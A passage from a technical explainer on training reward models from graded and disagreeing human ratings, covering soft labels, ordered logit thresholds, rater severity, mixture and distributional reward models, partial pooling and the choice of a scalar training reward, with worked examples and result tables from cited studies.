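This guarantee applies only when the finer scale keeps the coarser scale's values and adds new ones. A four-level scale at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, for example, lacks the midpoint of a three-level scale, so an evenly matched pair gets noisy labels instead of "same" every time. Raters also have to use the extra levels. If everyone chooses only the two extremes, five-level labels are as noisy as binary ones. The guarantee also covers only an upper bound on the loss, so experiments are needed to show whether the loss itself falls, and by how much.

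### Experiments with simulated raters

Liu and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma base models on labels of different granularity. For Llama, accuracy on data from a different source than the training set was:

| Training labels | Out-of-distribution accuracy, Llama | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.767 | |
| Three levels | 0.802 | 0.035 |
| Five levels | 0.810 | 0.008 |
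| Exact probabilities | 0.819 | 0.009 |

About two thirds of the total gain came from adding a "same" label. The later gains are small enough that chance could explain much of them, since an accuracy of 0.81 on a test of 3,000 pairs has a standard error of 0.007. However, testing all models on the same pairs makes comparisons between them more precise. Liu and colleagues also report that finer labels helped on data like the training set.

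The researchers generated these labels with a model instead of collecting them from people. They took reward differences from a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, rescaled them with a temperature of 20/3 and converted them into preference probabilities. They then drew the graded labels from their own two-value construction, which made the labels unbiased by design. The experiments show how useful finer labels are if they are unbiased, but they are not evidence that people's grades are unbiased.

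The simulated population also followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which real raters may not. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which introduced this family of reward models, found that the Bradley-Terry loss performed best among those it compared. Training on exact probabilities is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns to copy a larger model's outputs. In these experiments, coarser labels carry less information about those outputs, so some loss of accuracy is unsurprising. Human raters have no exact probability to report, so moving from three to five levels could add less information than it did here.

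In a second set of experiments, Liu and colleagues varied the share of tied pairs in the training data. They found that including some ties improved the reward model, but the out-of-distribution differences were small, so the results offer little guidance on the best share. In principle, some intermediate share must be best. Ties stop the model from assigning different rewards to similar responses, but a model can fit a dataset of only ties perfectly by giving every response the same reward.

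### Soft labels outside the simulation

Soft labels have performed less well with human grades. They had the lowest mean score of the six methods that Afsharrad and colleagues compared on the HelpSteer datasets, though their scores varied widely between base models.

The same researchers tested whether thresholds could recover the grades from a trained soft-label model. They froze its rewards, fitted thresholds to the reward differences and predicted the grades of 448 test pairs. The predictions were exactly right for 12.9% of pairs and within one grade for 47.8%. A model that learned its rewards and thresholds together reached 29.7% and 72.5%.

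This comparison probably overstates what soft labels lose. Picking one of the seven grades at random would be correct 14.3% of the time, so the fitted thresholds did worse than chance. The researchers adjusted only the thresholds, but the ordered logit also needs rewards on the right scale. A fairer test would also fit a single factor that multiplies all the frozen reward differences.

Researchers can also assign soft labels to pairs that seem ambiguous, whatever grade the rater gave. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* found that this did not help the reward model separate similar responses. This is expected, because training on a label near 0.5 pushes the model to give the two responses similar rewards. The benefit should instead be fewer overconfident rewards.

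Evidence from DPO complicates the picture further. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization*, an AI model supplied the soft labels, and the researchers trained policies with ordinary DPO, with the soft-label loss and with a method of their own. Their method uses the loss −log σ((2p − 1) × d), so a label near 0.5 has little influence, but any label above 0.5 keeps raising the difference without limit. An AI judge then compared the policies' responses with GPT-4's:

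| Task | DPO, win rate | Soft-label DPO, win rate | Geometric method, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning everyday activities | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
| Helpful conversation | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |

On the planning data, soft-label DPO nevertheless predicted preferences best on average. Ordinary DPO's accuracy was 94.0% on pairs like those in training but fell to 61.6% and 66.3% on pairs that included responses from two other models.

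*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* attributes the poor responses to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. In a toy problem with 100 actions, the soft-label loss fitted the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy still favoured a low-reward action that was common in the training data.

That failure reflects the strength of the penalty more than the labels. In DPO, d equals β times a difference of log probability ratios. A label of 0.75 sets a target of d = 1.10, which requires a difference of 11 between the log ratios when β is 0.1 but only 3.7 when β is 0.3. Losses without a finite target can move the policy further at the same β. A developer who wants accurate preference probabilities and a stronger policy could therefore keep the soft labels and lower β. The experiments suggest that a β chosen for ordinary DPO is a poor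 default for soft labels.

### Asking raters about other people

Graded labels are more likely to be unbiased if raters know that each grade stands for the share of a population that would prefer the response. Liu and colleagues propose stating this in the annotation guidelines, so that "slightly better" means that about 75% of the population would prefer the response. (Their simulations gave the same grade a value of 0.8.) Every rater then has the same definition, and developers don't have to guess what number a rater meant.

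A rater who is asked to predict other people's preferences may have to say that A is slightly better even though she prefers B, because she expects most people to disagree with her. This could be an advantage for questions of taste, since one person's rating then contains information about many people's preferences. But it could be harmful for a medical question, where a doctor might correctly predict that most people would like a confident, friendly answer that she knows is wrong.

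People also tend to overestimate how many others share their views, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Averaging reduces errors that differ randomly between raters, but not errors that most of them share.

Even careful estimates can violate the assumption. A rater who is unsure does best, on average, by moving her estimate towards a typical share. If 95% of people prefer A, unsure raters will therefore tend to report less than 95%, and the mean label for that pair will be too low even though each estimate is sensible.

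The same problem arises if a developer tries to find the right values by checking what grades mean in practice. Suppose that whenever one rater prefers a response, a second rater agrees 75% of the time. It seems natural to replace the labels 1 and 0 with 0.75 and 0.25. But for a pair where 90% of people prefer A, the mean label would then be

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70,

while the original labels would have averaged 0.90. "Pairs with this label have 75% support on average" and "the labels for each pair average to its support" are different conditions, and the soft-label loss needs the second. The hand-set values from 0.95 downwards cannot meet it for every pair, since no mixture of them averages 0.99.

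A population share of 0.5 can mean that everyone is indifferent or that two groups have firm, opposite preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (2025) found that standard Bradley-Terry reward models fail to account for such divergence between annotators.

### Where the two readings conflict

The threshold model and the unbiasedness assumption make different predictions about the same labels. Take an ordered logit with thresholds at −1 and 1 and a reward difference of 2. The probability of "better" is 0.73, of "same" 0.22 and of "worse" 0.05. With values of 1, 0.5 and 0, the mean label is

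0.73 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.84.

The Bradley-Terry probability is σ(2) = 0.88. The threshold model also gives 0.88 if raters have to pick a winner, because their impression of the difference is above zero with probability σ(2). The two readings can therefore imply the same probabilities for forced choices but different graded labels. If raters follow the threshold model, their graded labels are biased towards 0.5.

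More grades and hand-set soft labels can widen the gap. The next table shows what a soft-label model would learn from raters who follow an ordered logit. The seven-grade columns use thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and soft labels that fall from 0.95 for "much better" through 0.85 and 0.75 to 0.5 for "about the same".

| True reward difference | Forced-choice share | Mean label, three grades | Learned difference | Mean label, seven grades | Learned difference |
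|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.842 | 1.67 | 0.771 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.973 | 3.58 | 0.905 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 5.57 | 0.943 | 2.80 |

With three grades, the error is modest, at most 0.43 however large the true difference is. With seven grades, the learned differences are about half as large as the true ones and level off near the top, because no label corresponds to a difference above 2.94. The order of the responses is preserved in both cases, so the conflict matters only when a policy trains on the sizes of the differences.

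To decide between the readings, a developer could show the same pairs to two randomly chosen groups of raters. One group has to pick a winner, and the other can also answer "same". If the labels are unbiased, the mean label should match the forced-choice share. With thresholds at −1 and 1 and reward differences near 2, the mean label should be about 0.04 lower than that share. Detecting this gap would take roughly 940 judgements in each format, spread over many pairs. Wider thresholds would make the gap easier to detect, since it grows to 0.14 with thresholds at −2 and 2.

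A gap alone would not prove the threshold model right, because cautious estimates also move labels towards 0.5. The developer would need several independent grades per pair to see the whole distribution of labels. On a three-level scale, the two-value construction never gives the same pair both "better" and "worse", whereas the ordered logit gives "worse" about one time in 20 to a pair with a reward difference of 2. The same thresholds should also predict how often each label occurs at other reward differences.

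Ordinary ratings probably contain too many reversals for the two-value construction. In the study of AI memory described earlier, people failed to repeat their own preference in about a third of comparisons. But those raters were reporting what they preferred. Asking a third group to estimate what share of people would prefer each response would show whether the proposed wording brings the mean label closer to the forced-choice share. If it does not, the developer can instead fit thresholds to the graded labels already collected.

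## When raters disagree

When several people rate the same response, chance affects both who gives each label and how that person happens to answer that day. Liu and colleagues can leave these two sources of variation combined because their unbiased-crowd assumption concerns only the average label. A model meant to represent people's opinions has to separate them.

### Inconsistency, scale use and values

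Suppose rater j reads response i and forms the impression

u = r(i) + v(i, j) + e.

Suppose rater j's perception of response i is u = r(i) + v(i, j) + e, where r(i) is the response's average reward across raters, v(i, j) is how much more or less than average rater j values it, and e is noise that changes each time she rates it. She then compares u with her own thresholds, t(1, j), t(2, j) and so on, to choose a category. The ordinary ordered logit leaves out v and gives every rater the same thresholds, so it attributes all disagreement to e.

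Inconsistency (e) averages out over many ratings by the same person. Differences in scale use (the thresholds) lead a strict rater to call a response "ok" when others call it "good", even though she ranks the responses in the same order. Differences in values (v) change the order and persist across repeated ratings, so someone who dislikes long answers will keep marking them down.

| Data collected | What it can separate |
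|---|---|
| One label per response, no rater identities | None of the three |
| Several labels per response, no rater identities | The spread for each response, but not its source |
| Several labels per response, with rater identities | Scale use, as a shift that one rater shows on all responses |
| The same, plus repeat ratings by the same person | Inconsistency from values |

Knowing who gave each rating can also reveal a rater's values without repeat ratings if the rater treats similar responses alike, for example by marking down every long answer. Repeat ratings can be hard to interpret because people may remember an answer they gave ten minutes ago and may have changed their minds after a month. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that labels shift with the rater's state. Preference datasets often include timestamps, which can reveal such drift only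 if the dataset also shows which labels came from the same person.

The study of Chinese paintings described earlier had both repeats and identities, which allows a rough test. Ignoring ties, suppose all five experts choose the first painting with the same probability p, and let q = 1 − p. One expert repeats her verdict with probability 1 − 2pq, and all five agree with probability

p⁵ + q⁵ = 1 − 5pq + 5(pq)².

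The lowest repeat rate, 78%, gives pq = 0.11. If the experts differed only by chance, all five should agree on at least 51% of pairs, and variation in difficulty between pairs can only raise this figure. They agreed on 42.4%, so they probably had lasting differences in taste, although there were few repeats and the experts may have remembered some of them.

### What a mean or a majority loses

Suppose 20 people rate two responses from 1 to 5. Response X gets only 3s, and response Y gets ten 1s and ten 5s. Both have a mean of 3, so in a dataset that stores only the mean, Y looks middling even though no rater thought it was.

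Majority labels cause a different error. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes the usual practice of merging individual preferences by majority vote or rank aggregation before training. If 80% of people prefer A, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to individual votes gives a reward difference of 1.39. The majority of three raters prefers A about 90% of the time, so fitting the model to majority labels raises the difference to 2.15. With 15 raters, it rises to about 5.5. Collecting more votes makes the learned difference less accurate if only the winner is stored.

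Developers have often published only merged labels. *Diverging Preferences* released the individual annotations behind two datasets: HelpSteer2, whose original release excluded examples with high disagreement, and MultiPref, which has four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

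They also read samples of the diverging pairs to find the causes. Differences in response length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth in each. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotation mistakes.

This evidence supports the conclusion only partly. The researchers inferred the causes from the text and had no repeat ratings. If two answers are equally good but differ in length, a rater with no settled view on length may choose either one on different days. The resulting disagreement would look the same as a difference in taste between raters.

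Ratings can spread widely even when raters do not form opposing camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for such camps partly on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings. The highest and lowest ratings are at least two points apart for 43% of responses, and 24% of responses have both low and high ratings. But an ordinary ordered logit produces similar figures. With three raters and thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, the ratings span at least two points 44% of the time for a response with reward 0 and 38% of the time for one with reward 2. If "low" means the bottom two categories and "high" the top two, the response with reward 0 gets both low and high ratings 32% of the time, and the one with reward 2 does so 13% of the time. To show that raters form camps, one has to find more polarisation than independent draws from a single-peaked distribution would produce.

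### Why one reward cannot fit both responses

With enough raters, the ratings of X and Y would show such polarisation clearly. In an ordered logit with common thresholds and noise, Y gets half 1s only if σ(t(1) − r(Y)) = 0.5, so the lowest threshold must equal Y's reward. Y gets half 5s only if the highest threshold equals Y's reward too. All four thresholds then coincide, so categories 2, 3 and 4 have no width and no response, including X, can get a 3.

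Maximum likelihood gives X and Y the same reward and predicts 25% 1s, 50% 3s and 25% 5s for both. This prediction is too spread out for X and too concentrated for Y, and more data would not correct it.

### Strict and lenient raters

The simplest extension gives each rater a severity c(j), which shifts all her thresholds by the same amount:

P(label ≤ k) = σ(t(k) + c(j) − r(i)).

Suppose a strict rater has severity 1 and a lenient rater has severity −1, with the thresholds above. A response with reward 1 gets an average rating of 3.0 from the strict rater, while a response with reward 0 gets 3.5 from the lenient one, so the worse response is rated higher. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that averaging scores from different judges can cause the same error in leaderboards.

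Psychometricians more often put severity into an adjacent-category model, which they call the many-facet Rasch model:

log(p(k) / p(k−1)) = r(i) − c(j) − b(k).

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits an ordered-category model separately to human and AI ratings of summaries. The model also includes a term for each quality rated, because high scores are harder to get on some qualities than on others.

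Severity can be estimated only if the data connect the raters. If two groups of raters share no responses, adding 1 to every severity in one group and to the reward of every response it rated changes no prediction. A set of responses that many people rate solves this. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated for hatefulness. Seventy of the comments have over 200 annotations each, and these formed the basis of the original scale. In reward learning, the text of the responses also connects the raters, because the model has to give similar responses similar rewards whoever rated them.

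Differences in severity could explain the split over Y if strict raters gave it the 1s and lenient raters gave it the 5s, but those raters would then split over X too. Giving each rater separate thresholds does not help, because thresholds can only turn a shared ranking into different labels, and these raters rank the responses differently. A rater who gave X a 3 and Y a 1 must value X more, and one who gave X a 3 and Y a 5 must value Y more. If the same 20 people rated both responses consistently, they differ in values.

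The model may also treat a difference in values as a difference in severity. A person who rarely calls a comment hateful may be using the scale cautiously, or may have a different idea of what counts as hate. The model subtracts her severity in both cases. This is reasonable when raters broadly agree on the order of the items, but it can still discard a moral disagreement about which comments count as hateful.

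### Noise that differs between responses

Another extension gives each response its own noise scale:

P(label ≤ k) = σ((t(k) − r(i)) / s(i)).

Keep the same thresholds and let both responses have a reward of 0. With a noise scale of 0.2, X gets a 3 with probability 0.99. With a noise scale of 20, Y gets a 1 or a 5, each with probability 0.46, because most impressions fall below the lowest threshold or above the highest. Adding one number per response, the noise scale, is therefore enough to fit the example well.

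To fit a response that gets 67% 1s and 27% 5s, the model needs a noise scale s(i) of about 20 and a reward r(i) of about −17. A response that 95% of people rate 1 can have a noise scale of 1 and a reward of −6. The model then gives the lower reward to the response that over a quarter of people rated 5. Developers who use this model should limit s(i), or compare responses by their predicted label distributions instead of r(i). The model also cannot represent a response that gets only 2s and 4s when the middle intervals are equally wide, because single-peaked noise cannot make 3 less likely than both 2 and 4.

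With ordered labels and known thresholds, two cumulative probabilities are enough to solve for both r(i) and s(i). A choice between two responses gives only one probability, which depends on the reward difference divided by the noise, so it can't separate the two on its own. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) therefore assumes that both quantities depend on known features and fixes part of the noise function in advance.

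### Groups with different rewards

A mixture model assumes that raters belong to a few groups, each with its own reward for every response. If group g makes up a share w(g) of raters,

P(label = k) = w(1) × P(k | r₁(i)) + w(2) × P(k | r₂(i)) + …

A model with two equal groups of raters can fit the example if both groups share thresholds at −15, −5, 5 and 15. Both groups give X a reward of 0, so a rating of 3 is almost certain. One group gives Y a reward of −20 and the other gives it 20, so half of Y's ratings are 1s and half are 5s. The two rewards describe what each group thinks of Y, which a large noise scale does not.

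*MiCRo* (2025) applies the idea to comparisons. It fits a Bradley-Terry model for each group and lets the groups' shares vary with the prompt, which makes sense if, for example, raters care about different things in a medical answer than in a joke. With only one label per rater, groups with firm, opposing preferences look the same as raters who are all unsure. Several labels per rater make it possible to tell them apart, because members of a group will also agree on other pairs.

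*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses low-rank reward modelling, which learns a few reward functions shared by all raters and gives each rater a weight on each one. If one function favours brevity and another favours caution, a rater's reward might be 0.8 times the first plus 0.3 times the second. Each new rater then requires only a few weights instead of a whole reward model.

### What pooled comparisons teach a single reward

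Most developers train one reward model on everyone's comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the reward it learns represents. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, which instructions they followed or a random lapse.

Their main theorem is that Bradley-Terry training orders responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average share of wins against the others. At the best fit, the slope of the loss is zero, which makes each response's predicted average win rate equal its observed one (apart from a small term from the penalty on large rewards). A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so it also has a higher Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited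 data, pairs drawn uniformly and a model flexible enough to give every response any reward.

Borda count can go against a majority. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, and the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

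The trained model gives B the highest reward and predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when B actually wins 40%. If the developer removes C from the data, the model gives A a higher reward than B. How the model ranks two responses can therefore depend on which other responses are in the dataset.

The learned reward can also differ from the average of people's rewards, because comparisons do not record how strongly a person prefers one response to another. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while the few who need the grant benefit greatly from the information. If 80% of users lose 1 unit from the information and 20% gain 10, including it gives an average gain of 1.2 units, but the response without it is preferred in 80% of comparisons.

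Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that sees only comparisons with hidden context gets the order of average rewards wrong for some population. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) states a similar limit for populations of more than one annotator. However, under mild conditions the order is right if the hidden variation is independent and has the same distribution for every response. Ratings contain some of the information about strength of preference that comparisons leave out, but using it requires assuming that different people's units are comparable.

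### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to learn a distribution of rewards for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, and treats the rewards of two responses as independent normal draws:

P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)).

The model can learn the spread of a response's rewards from comparisons because divisive responses beat stronger opponents, and lose to weaker ones, more often than their mean rewards suggest. Against an opponent with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, a response with mean 0 wins 8% of the time if its standard deviation is 1, and 31% if it is 4. A second version of the model outputs a probability for each value in a fixed list of rewards, so the distribution can have several peaks.

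The researchers tested both on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They hid from the model which instruction applied, and measured

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within responses).

A lower r² means that hidden context accounts for more of the variation:

| Training data | r², normal version | r², fixed-list version |
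|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The fall in the last row is good evidence that the method can detect conflicting criteria, since the researchers knew the conflict was there. The exact figures are less informative, because the two versions give very different figures for the same data. A large spread also doesn't show whether people hold different values or one person is inconsistent, since both count as hidden context.

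### Training on individual annotations

*Diverging Preferences* tested whether reward models can identify divisive pairs in human data. The researchers trained models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on either majority labels or all individual labels, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. They measured detection as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair with strong opposing preferences as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which people agree; guessing would score 0.50.

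| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Normal distribution, earlier method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Normal distribution, new method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Probability of each rating | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

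Individual labels alone made the Bradley-Terry model's predictions less extreme, as one would expect, but did not help it detect divisive pairs.

The new normal method is an ordered probit on the reward difference, with fixed thresholds at ±0.5 and ±1.5 and noise that depends on the responses. It learns from ties and grades, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues' earlier method uses only the winner. It also accounts for the tendency of the two rewards to rise and fall together because the same person judges both responses. The last model is a softmax over the five ratings, trained on all annotators' scores for each response. It detected divisive pairs best but was slightly less accurate.

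These gains are modest. Only about 55 of the MultiPref test pairs and 75 of the HelpSteer2 pairs had strong opposing preferences, so each detection score has a standard error of roughly 0.04. A score of 0.65 means the model ranks about one in three such comparisons in the wrong order. The model can help select pairs for more human ratings, but it is too unreliable to replace those ratings.

More flexible distributions have not clearly solved the problem. Wang, He and colleagues use a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a reward. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 rewards, whose distribution can take any shape. On HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, the average distance between predicted and human distributions was 0.80 points on the rating scale, against 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every response. On correctness ratings,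 the model was also closer by this measure, but the baseline was slightly better on two others. The model also predicted distributions with several peaks for 38% of responses whose human helpfulness ratings were at most one point apart. The human distributions are themselves rough estimates, because each response has only three to five ratings.

A predicted spread of ratings can also have little to do with disagreement between raters. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a distribution over ratings from comparisons alone, and interprets its variance as the model's confidence. The training pushes preferred responses towards the top rating and rejected ones towards the bottom. A wide distribution may then mean that the model fails to distinguish the better response from the worse one, even if every rater could.

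### Too few labels per rater

One objection to rater-specific models is that most raters provide too few labels to fit them. Five ratings are hardly enough to estimate one person's severity, let alone four thresholds or a separate set of values.

Statisticians answer with partial pooling, which combines each rater's own data with what is typical of everyone:

estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × population average, with ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

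Here τ² is the variance of the true values between raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's own estimate, which shrinks as she provides more labels. Suppose raters' average generosity has a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale, and single ratings by one person have a standard deviation of 20. Then ω is 0.2 after one rating, 0.5 after four and 0.9 after 36. If a rater's first four scores average 12 points above the model's predictions, her estimated generosity is 6 points above average.

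In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) used a reward model trained on everyone's preferences to predict individual people's scores in PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Raj fitted a line from reward to score for each of 1,394 people. On held-out scores, the root-mean-square error was 25.52 points with one line for everybody, 23.73 with a separate line for each person and 23.33 with partial pooling.

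The advantage of pooling was larger for people with few ratings. Pooling beat the common line once there were at least 5 ratings per person, whereas separate lines needed 20 to match the common line. With about 3 ratings, however, pooling did worse than the common line. It also increased the error for 28% of people. Raj warns that pooling pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, which is a particular concern if they come from underrepresented groups.

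These results address the objection more for differences in how raters use the scale than for differences in their values. Correcting only each person's offset reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 8.6% for the full method. Adjusting scores with a rising line never changes which response a person is predicted to prefer, so accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%. The method also assumes continuous scores with normally distributed variation. On MultiPref's ordered labels, Raj's formula predicted an 18% improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.5%. For ordered labels, the natural counterpart is an ordered logit in which the severities c(j) follow a normal distribution with a variance learned from all raters.

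*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) pools preferences in a similar way, with an offset and a slope for each clinician who judged answers to questions about mental healthcare. Its model always ranked the answer preferred by the question's author in the top three of five, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model sometimes ranked it lower. The paper calls this measure less than ideal because the question's author can be wrong.

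There is less evidence on learning values from a few labels. *CoPL* (2025) tests personalised reward models with 8 labels from each of 10,000 users, but the users are simulated and belong to groups that the researchers defined. Real people may not fall into such clear groups, and 8 choices provide at most 8 bits of information about a person.

A developer may not need to know any individual's values, though. Two labels from each of thousands of raters can be enough to estimate how much severity varies across the population, because a strict rater tends to rate both responses lower than expected. With only one label per rater, severity can't be distinguished from noise. When the budget is fixed and the aim is to describe the population, it therefore makes sense to recruit many raters, have each rate several responses, and keep an anonymous rater identifier with every label.

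## Turning a rating distribution into a training reward

A rating model predicts the probability of each category for a response, but policy training needs a single number, and several summaries of the distribution can provide it. Under an ordered logit with shared thresholds, most of these summaries rank individual responses identically. They can still rank policies differently, because training averages the reward over a policy's responses.

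### Candidate rewards

Take the thresholds −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5 from the earlier five-category example, and let r be a response's reward on that scale.

- **Latent reward** is r itself. An extra unit counts the same everywhere, even far above the last threshold.
- **Expected rating**, the average category number, equals 1 + σ(r + 2) + σ(r + 0.5) + σ(r − 1) + σ(r − 2.5), since a rating of k has passed k − 1 thresholds. It rewards moving responses across thresholds and almost ignores improvement beyond the last one.
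- **Threshold probability** is σ(r − t), where t is the lower threshold of a chosen category. For "good or better" it is σ(r − 1). It mainly rewards getting borderline responses over that threshold.
- **A low quantile** is the value that only a small share of the distribution falls below, such as 10%. It rewards responses that few people would receive badly.
- **A mean reduced for uncertainty** is m − λs², where m is the mean reward, s its standard deviation and λ the strength of the penalty. It rewards responses that score well with little doubt.

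The last two don't change how responses are ranked in a plain ordered logit. Ten per cent of raters' impressions fall below r − log 9, or about r − 2.20, so the low quantile subtracts the same constant from every response's reward. These two methods change the ranking only if the spread of impressions differs between responses, as it does in the distributional models described earlier.

If the spread measures disagreement between raters, penalising it steers a policy away from divisive responses, such as a joke that half of people love. If the spread measures the reward model's own uncertainty, the penalty instead steers the policy away from unfamiliar responses, which is more relevant to protecting against errors in the reward model.

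### Two policies

Suppose policy A always earns a latent reward of 0.4, while policy B earns 4.4 or −3.4 with equal chance.

| Reward | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent reward | 0.40 | 0.50 | B |
| Expected rating | 3.09 | 3.05 | A |
| Probability of "ok" or better | 0.71 | 0.52 | A |
| Probability of "good" or better | 0.35 | 0.49 | B |
| Logarithm of the probability of "good" or better | −1.04 | −2.22 | A |
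| 10th percentile of impressions | −1.80 | −1.70 | B |

Compared with A, B gains 4.0 units of latent reward on its good responses and loses 3.8 on its bad ones. The gain in expected rating is 1.74, smaller than the loss of 1.83, because part of the latent gain lies above the top threshold.

A penalty for uncertainty can also reverse the decision. If the reward model has a standard deviation of 1 for B's good response and 0 for the others, λ = 0.5 lowers that response's reward from 4.4 to 3.9. B's average reward then falls to 0.25, below A's 0.4.

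Mean latent reward and expected rating can disagree even when two policies' mean latent rewards are far apart. A policy that earns a latent reward of 20 or −6 with equal probability has a mean of 7, far above A's, but an expected rating of only 3.01.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which two reward functions form a "hackable" pair if some policy does better than another according to one function and worse according to the other. Latent reward and expected rating meet this definition even though they rank individual responses identically.

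Which policy is better depends on the use. B may suit someone who wants ideas for a poem and can throw away the bad ones. A is safer for medical questions, where a patient might act on a bad answer.

### Why ordered labels cannot settle the choice

In a response-by-response comparison of the two policies, B wins half the time and loses half the time, so order alone gives no reason to prefer either policy. The choice depends on whether the step from 0.4 to 4.4 is worth more than the step from −3.4 to 0.4.

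Ordered labels don't contain this information. If the same increasing function transforms every rater's impression and every threshold, each impression stays between the same two thresholds, so no label changes. But a function that stretches the top of the scale raises B's average relative to A's, and one that stretches the bottom lowers it.

The ordered logit rules out most of these transformations by assuming that the noise has the same logistic distribution at every reward. This assumption turns label frequencies into distances, and the decision can depend on it. Suppose raters report only whether a response is at least "ok", and they say yes 99.3% of the time for B's good response, 71.1% for A's response and 5.2% for B's bad one. A logit and a probit can both fit these frequencies exactly:

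| Noise distribution | B's good response | A's response | B's bad response | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 4.90 | 0.90 | −2.90 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 2.44 | 0.56 | −1.62 | 0.41 |

The rewards here are distances from the "ok" threshold. B scores higher under the logit and A scores higher under the probit. More yes-or-no answers about these three responses, however many, would not show which is right.

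With five categories, a single reward must fit four cumulative probabilities at once, so enough labels can show which noise distribution fits better. Even with the correct distribution, the gap in latent reward between two responses only measures how reliably raters tell them apart. If raters notice a spelling mistake almost every time but often disagree about which of two treatment plans is safer, the spelling mistake will produce the larger gap, although it matters much less.

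The expected rating doesn't avoid the problem, because it depends on the numbers assigned to the categories. Coding "very good" as 5.2 instead of 5 would give B the higher expected rating, 3.13 to A's 3.11. With the logarithmic targets that Wu and colleagues assign to ratings of 50-step segments of robot behaviour, A would average 3.64 and B 2.62.

A developer who cares about the trade-off should ask people about it directly. For example, raters could choose between an assistant whose answers are always "ok" and one whose answers are "very good" half the time and "very bad" the other half. Varying the proportions would show how much more a "very good" answer is worth to raters.

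### Averaging a judge's ratings

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and they too must choose how to reduce a distribution of ratings to a single number. The simplest method takes the judge's most probable rating. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared this with the average of all ratings, weighted by the judge's token probabilities. They tested GPT-4o and three smaller models on pairs of responses with known human preferences. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

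When the judges rated single responses from 1 to 9 without explaining their reasoning, RewardBench accuracy was:

| Judge | Most probable rating | Average rating | Average minus downside risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 79.9% |

Almost all of the gain from averaging came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable ratings tied on 17% of pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. Averaging ranked 72% of those pairs correctly, which accounts for about 3.7 percentage points (0.17 × 0.22) of the 4.0-point gain. For Llama, breaking ties accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points by the same calculation. Averaging therefore recovers slight preferences that are lost in whole-number ratings, but it does little to correct the judge's clear mistakes.

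The method in the last column subtracts a measure of how far the judge's ratings could fall below their mean. Its lead of about half a point could be due to chance, so it is little evidence that the subtraction helps.

Asking the judge to reason before rating reduced the benefit of using the average rating, because after writing out one line of reasoning, the judge gives nearly all the probability to one rating. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings fell from 10% of the scale to 4%, and Llama's accuracy with the average rating fell from 79.3% to 72.7%.

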